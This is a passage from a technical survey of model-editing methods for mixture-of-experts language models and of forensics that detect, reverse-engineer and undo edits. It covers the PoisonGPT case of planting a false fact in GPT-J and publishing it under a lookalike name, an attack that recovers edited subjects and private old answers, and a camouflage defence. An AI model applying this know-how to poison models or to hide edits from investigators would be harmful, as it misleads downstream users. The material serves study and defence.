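Each expert n is a gated MLP with its own down-projection Wₙ, so the same subject produces a different key kₙ in each. The router's weights gₙ add up to 1 and are zero for experts it does not select.

Editing only one of the active experts would take little compute but would be unreliable. The router weight scales that expert's contribution, and the edit has no effect if the router picks other experts when the question is reworded.

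There is a way to treat the layer as a single memory again. Put the weighted keys on top of one another in one long column ψ = (g₁k₁, g₂k₂, …), and the matrices side by side in one wide matrix W = [W₁ W₂ …]. Then v = Wψ, and everything derived for a single matrix applies. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, set up the corresponding least-squares problem, which in this notation is to minimise

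‖ΔΨ − R‖² + ‖ΔΨ₀‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

The columns of Ψ are the long keys of the edited facts, those of Ψ₀ are the long keys of text to preserve, and R contains the residuals. This is MEMIT's objective plus a last term that limits the size of the change.

The obstacle is the length of ψ. With 128 experts and 1,000 entries per expert, a long key has 128,000 entries, and the covariance has 16.4 billion, which take up about 65 GB per layer at four bytes each. The time to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its number of rows, so inverting this one would take about two million times as long as inverting a single expert's.

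Edits to MoE models can also change which experts run in later layers, a problem that dense models don't have. The edit changes the running vector, which the routers in those layers use to pick experts. Suppose a router picks the top two of three experts, with scores of 3.0, 2.0 and 1.9. The second expert then supplies 27% of the mixture. If an edit raises the third score by 0.2, the router drops the second expert and gives the third a weight of 29%. This small change to the vector replaces more than a quarter of the layer's mixture and alters the input to the layers above.

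### MoEEdit: one expert at a time

Gu and colleagues give each expert its own version of AlphaEdit's projection, Pₙ, which blocks changes along directions that the expert's preserved keys use. If those keys get the same output as before, neither the running vector nor later routing changes. The preservation term then drops out of the objective.

The projection is stricter than necessary because it requires each expert's change to be zero on the preserved keys, while the layer's output would stay the same if the changes only cancelled in the sum. The benefit is that the preserved keys no longer make one expert's update depend on another's.

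For a single edit with residual r, the remaining problem has a simple solution. Writing k̃ₙ for the projected key Pₙkₙ, expert n changes by

Δₙ = gₙ r k̃ₙᵀ / (λ + Σₘ gₘ²‖k̃ₘ‖²)

Each active expert receives a rank-one update, and the updates share the column r. An expert's share of the total change is proportional to the square of its router weight. If two experts have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and projected keys of equal length, the first accounts for 94% of the change.

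To edit a batch of facts, Gu and colleagues solve for one expert at a time while holding the others fixed, then repeat the pass. Each step inverts a matrix only as large as one expert's key. Because the objective has a single minimum, the passes approach the direct solution. Most of the gain came within 6 to 10 passes, though the main experiments used only 4 on Qwen3.

They made 1,000 edits in batches of 50, changing layers 3 to 7 of Qwen3-30B-A3B and layer 5 of GPT-OSS-20B. The table gives CounterFact scores in percent. UnKE is an editor developed for longer, unstructured texts.

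| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Unedited | 13.3 | 15.1 | 84.5 |
| | Constrained fine-tuning | 82.4 | 22.8 | 71.5 |
| | UnKE | 89.3 | 82.9 | 48.2 |
| | MoEEdit | 99.3 | 94.1 | 81.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Unedited | 11.8 | 14.7 | 84.5 |
| | Fine-tuning | 83.4 | 58.4 | 55.7 |
| | UnKE | 78.0 | 44.4 | 73.9 |
| | MoEEdit | 95.9 | 44.1 | 81.1 |

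On Qwen3, these scores are close to ROME's for single edits in dense models. GPT-OSS still favours the old answer on more than half of the paraphrases. Fine-tuning's generalization score on GPT-OSS is 14 points higher, a difference Gu and colleagues describe as "slightly higher".

The comparison also lacks a simple version of ROME or MEMIT, and some baselines are very weak. On zsRE, fine-tuning lowered Qwen3's accuracy on the edited questions from 41.3% to 6.4%, while MoEEdit raised it to 84.5%.

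To measure how much editing changed routing, the researchers divided the number of experts picked both before and after editing by the number picked at either time. If one of eight experts changes, the result is 7/9, or 78%. MoEEdit scored 87% to 90% on Qwen3, which corresponds to an average of about 0.5 experts replaced out of eight. Without the projection it scored about 73%, and fine-tuning scored 24% to 31%.

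The scores were almost identical for edited and unedited facts. A perfect projection would leave the routing of unedited facts unchanged, so part of the disturbance gets through. This may be because the projection is computed from too few keys per expert. With 8 of 128 experts active, 100,000 tokens would give an expert only about 6,250 keys on average, and rarely used experts far fewer. The projection lets the update use any direction missing from an expert's sample, even if unedited facts depend on it.

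### A direct solution after all

Gu and colleagues considered the direct solution impractical. Maksimov and colleagues point out that the large inversion is unnecessary, because of the identity

Ψᵀ(ΨΨᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (ΨᵀΨ + λI)⁻¹Ψᵀ

In the example above, the matrix on the left has 128,000 rows and columns. The one on the right has one row and one column per edit, so a batch of 50 facts needs only a 50 × 50 inversion, however many experts there are. The inversion can be this small only because the projections handle preservation. Putting the term ‖ΔΨ₀‖² back in the objective would bring back the huge covariance matrix.

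MoEEdit collects new keys and solves again at every layer. Maksimov and colleagues save more time by solving only at the last edited layer and writing scaled-down copies of the change into the layers below. The direct solution generalized poorly with this shortcut, and they attribute this to the solution ignoring what the experts have in common after being trained together.

Their method, MoTE (MoE Tucker Editor), therefore limits the update to patterns already present in the weights. It stacks the experts' matrices into a three-dimensional array and extracts the main directions along each dimension, a technique called Tucker decomposition. Expert j then changes by

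Δⱼ = U_out (uⱼ₁G₁ + uⱼ₂G₂ + …) U_inᵀ Pⱼ

The columns of U_in and U_out are input and output directions shared by all experts, and the numbers u determine how much each expert takes part in each pattern. All of these come from the existing weights, so only the small matrices G are unknown, and a least-squares formula gives them directly.

The table shows 1,000 CounterFact edits. The times leave out the search for the value vectors.

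| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoEEdit | 97.9 | 86.5 | 83.5 | 477 |
| | Direct solution with shortcut | 94.8 | 69.7 | 83.7 | 82 |
| | MoTE | 97.0 | 82.6 | 79.6 | 77 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MoEEdit | 96.9 | 38.8 | 80.9 | 469 |
| | Direct solution with shortcut | 89.3 | 40.6 | 81.7 | 101 |
| | MoTE | 94.6 | 37.6 | 81.9 | 89 |
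| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | MoEEdit | 93.4 | 78.6 | 77.8 | 717 |
| | Direct solution with shortcut | 82.3 | 54.4 | 81.3 | 121 |
| | MoTE | 89.2 | 68.4 | 75.3 | 113 |

MoTE is five to six times as fast as MoEEdit, but the direct solution with the same shortcut is nearly as fast, so most of the speedup comes from solving once instead of at every layer. The Tucker step recovers some of the quality lost to the shortcut on the two Qwen models. Maksimov and colleagues don't report a direct solution without the shortcut. Such a solution would minimise the same objective as MoEEdit, so it should reach about the same quality, and the poor generalization may be weak evidence about shared structure among experts.

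The time saved is also a small part of the total. If finding the value for each fact takes 2.4 seconds, as it did for MEMIT on GPT-J, then 1,000 facts take 40 minutes before either solver starts. MoTE would then shorten the total time on Qwen3 by about 14%.

Maksimov and colleagues report 86.5% generalization for MoEEdit on Qwen3, while the MoEEdit paper reports 94.1%. They name a later version of the model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, which could explain the difference. But their figures for the unedited model and the fine-tuning baselines match the earlier paper to the second decimal, so they presumably copied them. MoEEdit's paraphrase results on GPT-OSS were again weak, even though Maksimov and colleagues edited three layers of that model instead of one.

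MoTE disturbs routing more than MoEEdit does. Its routing similarity scores on Qwen3 were 60% to 74%, which corresponds to replacing between one and two experts out of eight. Yet its specificity was only about four points lower than MoEEdit's on Qwen3, and a point higher on GPT-OSS. Either routing matters less than Gu and colleagues suggest, or the neighborhood prompts don't measure the harm, as is the case for other side effects. Neither paper tests the edited models on general benchmarks like those that revealed the damage in Llama 2.

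### How much of ROME's recipe survives

The search for v\* needed the least adaptation. It replaces the output of a matrix or layer and optimizes the replacement by gradient descent, so it works the same way whether one MLP or eight experts produced that output. The closed-form step also still works wherever a layer applies a matrix to a key, although the key may be a gated product, a mixture of several tokens or a stack of experts' keys.

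Taking the key at the subject's last token also worked in Mamba. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that this is because a model reading text in order can first recognise the subject at the end of its name, and recalling facts there is useful for everything that follows. They expect other models that read from left to right to behave the same way.

Tracing gave no clear answer about which matrix to edit in Mamba, so trial edits determined the choice. ROME's covariance did not carry over to MoE layers in its original form, and both MoE editors replace it with a projection for each expert. Without this projection, MoTE's efficacy, generalization and specificity all fell to about 50% on Qwen3, no better than choosing between the old and new answers at random.

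## Detecting, reading and reversing edits in a model's weights, 2023 to 2026

A ROME edit takes seconds and barely affects ordinary benchmarks, so someone could use it to plant a falsehood in a model that other people download. Huynh and Hardouin demonstrated this for the company Mithril Security in *PoisonGPT* (2023). They took GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI had published, and used ROME to insert the false claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man to land on the moon. They then uploaded the edited model to the sharing site Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the h.

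According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a notice on the page told users that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. The notice did not mention the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the page after the authors made the experiment public. Red Hat Research's *LLM Forensics* cites the case as an example of a fact injection attack.

The two models' accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed by only 0.1%. Huynh and Hardouin conclude that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. That is plausible for general benchmarks, but ToxiGen was unlikely to reveal this edit because it doesn't test knowledge of space travel. They also claim that the model answers everything except the target prompt accurately, which one benchmark can't establish. ROME edits to GPT-J usually also change the answers to other questions about the same subject,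 so a few more questions about the first moon landing might well have exposed the edit.

What an investigator can learn depends on whether they have the weights from before and after the edit, only the edited weights, or only the model's outputs. In the PoisonGPT case, the original GPT-J was public, so anyone suspicious of the edited copy could have compared the two.

### Subtracting the old weights from the new

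Subtracting the old matrix from the new one gives Δ, and restoring the old matrix undoes the edit. Finding out what the edit was about takes one more step. The row of Δ points along C⁻¹k\*, so multiplying by C recovers the direction of the key:

ΔC = e k\*ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Every row of ΔC is a multiple of k\*. In the two-dimensional example, the nonzero row of Δ is (0.4, 1.6), which is parallel to (0.25, 1). Multiplying this row by C = diag(4, 1) gives (1.6, 1.6), which is parallel to the edited key, (1, 1). The key's length remains unknown, because doubling both k\* and e would give the same Δ.

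A recovered key is a list of numbers, so the investigator still has to find the subject that produces it. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, test candidate subjects. They put each one into a sentence such as "The mother tongue of … is", run the old model, and take the key at the last token of the subject's name. The best match is the candidate whose key has the highest cosine similarity to the recovered key. The sentence need not resemble the one used for the edit, because the key depends mostly on the name.

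For ROME, this attack found the right subject among roughly 2,000 candidates in all 30 tests. There were five tests on each of two datasets for each of three models: GPT-J, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. With so few tests, the true success rate could be somewhat below 100%.

The approach extends to many edits at once. The rank of MEMIT's update normally equals the number of edited facts, and the rows of ΔC span the same space as the keys of those facts. Sun and colleagues therefore score each candidate by how much of its key lies in that space. They use the lowest edited layer, where the keys don't yet reflect changes made in other layers. For AlphaEdit, they replace C with the method's projection P.

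The table shows the percentage of edited subjects found after 100 simultaneous CounterFact edits. For comparison, the researchers ranked candidates by how much the model's next-token probabilities had changed, without using the weights.

| Model | MEMIT, from weights | MEMIT, from outputs | AlphaEdit, from weights | AlphaEdit, from outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 95 | 88 | 96 | 86 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 99 | 68 | 99 | 45 |
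| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 94 | 59 | 95 | 51 |

The attack always returns as many subjects as there are edits, so 95% recall also means that five of the 100 names it returns are wrong. The candidate list always included the true subjects, but the attack would have returned names even if it had not. Expanding the list to ten million names lowered recall by at most 3%. Recall also stayed above 95% when the researchers combined the changes from two to ten successive rounds of editing.

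The attacker needs to know the editing method and, for ROME and MEMIT, to have an estimate of C, but neither requirement is much of an obstacle. Against MEMIT, a C computed from 100 text samples worked as well as one from 100,000, and the choice of public text collection made little difference. The attacker needs far less data than an editor because it only has to multiply by C, not invert it.

Fine-tuning between the two releases would probably be a bigger problem. The difference in weights would then be Δ plus the change from training, which usually has a much higher rank. A large ROME edit might still stand out as the largest component, but the number of edits could no longer be inferred from the rank. Sun and colleagues compared models immediately before and after editing, so their success rates don't cover this case.

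### From the subject to the old answer

Since the key reveals almost nothing about the relation, Sun and colleagues look for the prompt on which the model has become much more certain. They measure uncertainty by the entropy H of the next-token probabilities, and score each candidate prompt by

(H_before − H_after) / H_after

The score is 39 if the entropy falls from 4 to 0.1, but only 1 if it falls from 4 to 2. Once the attacker has a subject and a prompt, they run the prompt on the old model to get the old answer.

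After 100 MEMIT edits, the attack did as follows with a list of 1,000 candidate prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and model | Right prompt ranked first | Right prompt in top 20 | Old answer from first prompt | Old answer from top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, GPT-J | 50 | 99 | 35 | 78 |
| CounterFact, Llama 3 | 51 | 94 | 32 | 74 |
| CounterFact, Qwen2.5 | 47 | 97 | 33 | 81 |
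| zsRE, GPT-J | 32 | 83 | 28 | 62 |
| zsRE, Llama 3 | 33 | 76 | 7 | 42 |
| zsRE, Qwen2.5 | 8 | 55 | 25 | 65 |

On zsRE, Qwen2.5 gave the old answer more often than the attack identified the exact prompt, presumably because another wording of the same question can produce the same answer. An attacker who uses the top 20 prompts must still work out which of up to 20 answers is right.

For single ROME edits, the right CounterFact prompt always ranked in the top 20, but it ranked first in only one to three of the five tests per model.

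Bleedover helps explain why the relation is harder to recover than the subject. An edit can make the model more certain about many questions on one subject, which makes it harder to tell which one the editor meant to change. In one edit about where the band Anaal Nathrakh was created, the right prompt ranked only 17th, below several about other kinds of location, such as a headquarters.

This is a problem for edits meant to protect privacy. Suppose a developer edits a model so that it no longer reveals Alice's phone number, then publishes the new weights while copies of the old ones still circulate. An attacker who had no particular reason to ask about Alice could compare the two versions, learn that the edit concerned her, and get her number from the old model.

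The experiments used public facts from CounterFact and zsRE, so they don't show how often the attack would recover real private data. The attacker also needs a candidate list that includes Alice. But the ten-million-name test suggests that a very long list would work, and Sun and colleagues expect that future attacks may not need one. The attacker can't compute Δ if nobody outside the company ever had the old weights.

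### Hiding the key behind a decoy

Sun and colleagues also propose a defence, *subspace camouflage*, which mixes the key of an unrelated subject into the row of the update:

k̃ = k\* + α (‖k\*‖ / ‖k_d‖) k_d

Δ = e(C⁻¹k̃)ᵀ / (k̃ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Here k_d is the decoy's key, and α sets how much of it to add. The update still changes the output for k\* by exactly e, but multiplying the update by C now reveals k̃.

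In the two-dimensional example, the decoy (−1, 1) with α = 1 gives k̃ = (0, 2), and the second row of Δ becomes (0, 2). The attacker recovers the direction (0, 1) instead of (1, 1). The total squared disturbance of the five stored keys rises from 3.2 to 4. Some increase is unavoidable, because ROME's own update minimises this total.

The new denominator combines two different keys, like the one in ROME's released code, so anyone applying the change should first check that the denominator isn't close to zero.

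The protection was modest for single ROME edits. On Llama 3 with α = 9, the true subject's average rank moved from 1 to about 17 on CounterFact and 30 on zsRE, so an attacker would still have narrowed 2,000 candidates to a few dozen. For 100 MEMIT edits, the average rank started at 51, about the lowest possible for 100 subjects, and α = 5 moved it to 394 with no loss of efficacy. AlphaEdit's average rank was similar at that setting, but at α = 7 its efficacy fell to 46%.

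Camouflage also partly hid edits from the attack that compares outputs. At α = 7, this attack found none of the edited subjects, down from 66% without camouflage. Random guessing would find about 5%, so outputs had probably changed more for other subjects than for the edited ones. An editor would normally want to avoid this side effect, and Sun and colleagues report more false statements about the decoys once α reaches 3.

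### Finding an edit without the original

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, study the case where the investigator has only the edited weights. The first task is to find the edited layer. All rows of a rank-one update are multiples of one vector, so the update moves each row of the weight matrix either along that vector or opposite to it. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, over 80% of the rows moved the same way, which made the rows of the edited matrix more similar to one another.

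Editing raised the average cosine similarity between two rows of GPT-2 XL's edited matrix from 0.00009 to between 0.006 and 0.018, depending on the relation. In GPT-J, it rose from 0.0002 to between 0.0016 and 0.0053. The values after editing were clearly different from those of the unedited layers. Llama 3 8B did not show this increase. About half its rows moved in one direction and half in the opposite direction, and the average similarity stayed close to zero.

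A second test works on Llama 3 too, though less clearly. It removes the matrix's largest components one by one, up to 15, and counts how many different continuations the model produces for ordinary text. An edit is likely to be among those components, so removing them should change an edited model more than an unedited one. GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 continuations with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited ones. For Llama 3, the figures were 1.84 and 1.36. Youssef and colleagues compare averages and don't report how often the test would flag an unedited model.

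The edited matrix also contains some information about the fact's relation. A simple classifier trained on 50 edited matrices per relation picked the correct relation out of 30 in 65% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 57% for GPT-J and 27% for Llama 3, compared with about 4% by chance.

The new object is much easier to recover. The researchers' method, EditScope, gives the model five meaningless input tokens and inserts an edited matrix. It then trains the other weights of one layer until the model outputs the object that the edit installed. After training on 600 edited matrices, the model had to name the object for matrices it had not seen. The results for ROME were:

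| Model | Relations seen in training | New relations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 87.5 |

Accuracy was nearly as high for r-ROME, the repaired version of ROME, and for MEMIT on Qwen2.5, but it was only 66% for MEMIT on Mistral and below 3% for AlphaEdit. Youssef and colleagues attribute the success with ROME to editing overfit, the tendency of an edit to make the new object far too probable. They think AlphaEdit largely avoids this.

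EditScope has two practical limits. First, its trained model outputs an answer for any matrix, so it can interpret a known edit but can't detect whether a matrix was edited. Second, the researchers made their training edits on the original model. An investigator who had that model could subtract its weights from the suspicious ones. Without it, they would have to make the training edits on the suspicious matrix, and it is an open question whether that would work.

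### Removing the largest components

To reverse an edit, Youssef and colleagues use the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by size:

Ŵ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

A ROME edit adds a single rank-one matrix, Δ, to the original weight matrix W, which in GPT-2 XL is a sum of up to 1,600 rank-one terms. If the edit is large enough, it dominates the first few terms of the edited matrix, and deleting them removes the edit. The first term's cosine similarity to Δ was 0.98 in edited GPT-2 XL and 0.77 in GPT-J. In Llama 3, edits were spread over several terms, none with an average similarity above 0.37.

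An investigator doesn't know the original answers, so they can't pick the number of terms that works best for each edit. The results below are for ROME, with 15 terms removed from every model. The first two columns are percentages of 310 edits, and the last is the KL divergence from the unedited model before and after removal.

| Model | Original next token restored | Edit still present | KL divergence |
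|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 93.9 | 1.0 | 6.04 → 0.01 |
| GPT-J | 78.7 | 2.3 | 11.57 → 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0 | 6.5 | 10.07 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.6 | 24.5 | 8.99 → 1.53 |

These results are strong, at least for the first three models, because the method needs no training and no information about the fact. In Qwen2.5, a quarter of the edits remained. In one example, the model still gave Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series.

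"Restored" means only that the model's next token is the same as before the edit, and that token often does not state the fact that was edited. For example, unedited GPT-2 XL continues "Concha Espina passed away at" with "the age of 84". The falling KL divergence is better evidence because it compares all the probabilities.

Removing terms did not make edited Llama 3 worse on six language tasks. An investigator might also apply the method to an unedited model. The continuation counts suggest that this would change the model's output on some texts, but not most.

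Other editors are harder to undo. For single MEMIT edits, the best results were 55% on Qwen2.5 and 75% on Mistral, with more than 30 terms removed from every edited matrix. For AlphaEdit, the best results were 81% on GPT-2 XL and 64% on Llama 3, but only after the researchers removed 475 and 2,162 terms, respectively. When they made 1,000 edits at once, AlphaEdit's figures hardly changed, and MEMIT's fell to between 47% and 67% in the three models tested. These are all best cases, because the researchers chose the number of terms after seeing the results.

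### One mask for many edits

Holmov and colleagues trained their mask K, which also blocks many new edits, on 3,000 ROME edits, each with its own edited matrix Ŵ. The masked matrix is Ŵ ⊙ K, where K has a zero for every weight to remove and a one for the rest. The loss is lower when the mask makes the old answer more probable than the new one, and higher when it removes more than a tenth of the weights or moves the outputs away from the unedited model's.

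They then applied the same mask to 1,700 edits that it had not seen:

| Model | Weights set to zero | Old answer beats new | Top token as before the edit | Perplexity: unedited, edited, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% | 17.80, 44.51, 25.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% | 9.46, 9.59, 10.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% | 7.43, 8.07, 7.76 |

In GPT-2 XL, the success rate ranged from about 75% to 90% depending on the relation, and it was 77% for ten relations not in the training set. In Llama 3.2, new relations lowered the success rate to 59%.

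The 82% may be close to full restoration, because unedited GPT-2 XL preferred the true answer on only about 78% of CounterFact's edit prompts in the 2022 tests.

The mean perplexity of 44.51 can't include every edit. An appendix lists one disabling edit with a perplexity of 21.8 million, which alone would add almost 13,000 to an average over 1,700 edits. The mask lowered that perplexity to 55, so it can also repair severe damage.

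When an edit has done little damage, applying the mask harms the model. It raised perplexity slightly for ROME on Llama 3.2 and for MEMIT on all three models. For MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, perplexity rose from 17.9 after editing to 19.0 with the mask. The mask would probably do similar damage to an unedited model.

The method also requires the investigator to know which layer and editor to expect, and to have a few thousand known edits to train on. Holmov and colleagues suggest keeping such a mask on to block new edits, but since ROME works at many layers, an attacker could presumably edit a different layer.

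### Does the old fact survive?

Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact rather than overwrite it. The results on unseen edits support the first part of this conclusion, that the old fact is suppressed. A single mask used for every edit cannot store the right answers to 1,700 facts it was not trained on, so the answers must come from the remaining weights.

Edited weights probably still retain the information needed to recover the old value, since a ROME edit only adds the rank-one matrix Δ to the original weights W. The edit overwrites the old value in the sense that the layer stops producing it for the edited key, but anything that cancels most of Δ will bring it back.

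The old answer may also come from other layers. With AlphaEdit on Llama 3, the model still returned to its original next token in 64% of cases after the largest 2,162 of the 4,096 terms in each edited matrix were removed. This suggests that the edited matrices aren't the only source of the old answers, but it doesn't prove it, because some of those tokens will be generic words such as "the".

An edit may not be enough to remove private information from a model, even when the old weights are secret, because someone with only the edited model could delete the largest components of its matrices and ask again. The studies described here all replaced one public fact with another, so this method is untested on deleted private information such as a phone number.

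### Detection from activations and outputs

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group as *Tracing and Reversing Edits*, trains classifiers to judge whether a given fact has been edited. Their input is either the model's hidden states or its next-token probabilities for a prompt. The classifiers detected edits reliably in two models and with four editing methods, even with little training data. They also worked when the training and test data came from different models and datasets.

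The investigator has to supply the facts to check, and if few of them have been edited, false alarms can far outnumber real edits. If one fact in 100,000 has been edited, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 1,000 false alarms. *Has this Fact been Edited?* leaves to future work how to tell whether a model has any edits at all, how to detect edits across editing methods, and how to detect them from outputs alone.

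Comparing the outputs of the original and edited models, when both are available, works well for identifying a single edit. In the ROME tests by Sun and colleagues, the subject whose next-token probabilities changed most was the edited one in 29 of 30 cases.

An investigator who has only the edited model's outputs can look for suspiciously confident answers. Holmov and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL gave new answers an average probability of 87% after ROME edits, compared with only 4.5% for the original answers before editing. In Llama 3.2, both averages were below 0.02%, so checking confidence would not have revealed the edits.

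Confidence is more useful once the investigator suspects a particular subject. Sun and colleagues ranked prompts by how certain the edited model was of its answer, without consulting the original model. On CounterFact, this ranked the right prompt first at least 13 percentage points less often than comparing the two models did, but placed it in the top 20 only about two points less often. A model can be very confident about an unedited fact, so the investigator would still have to check those 20 answers against another source.
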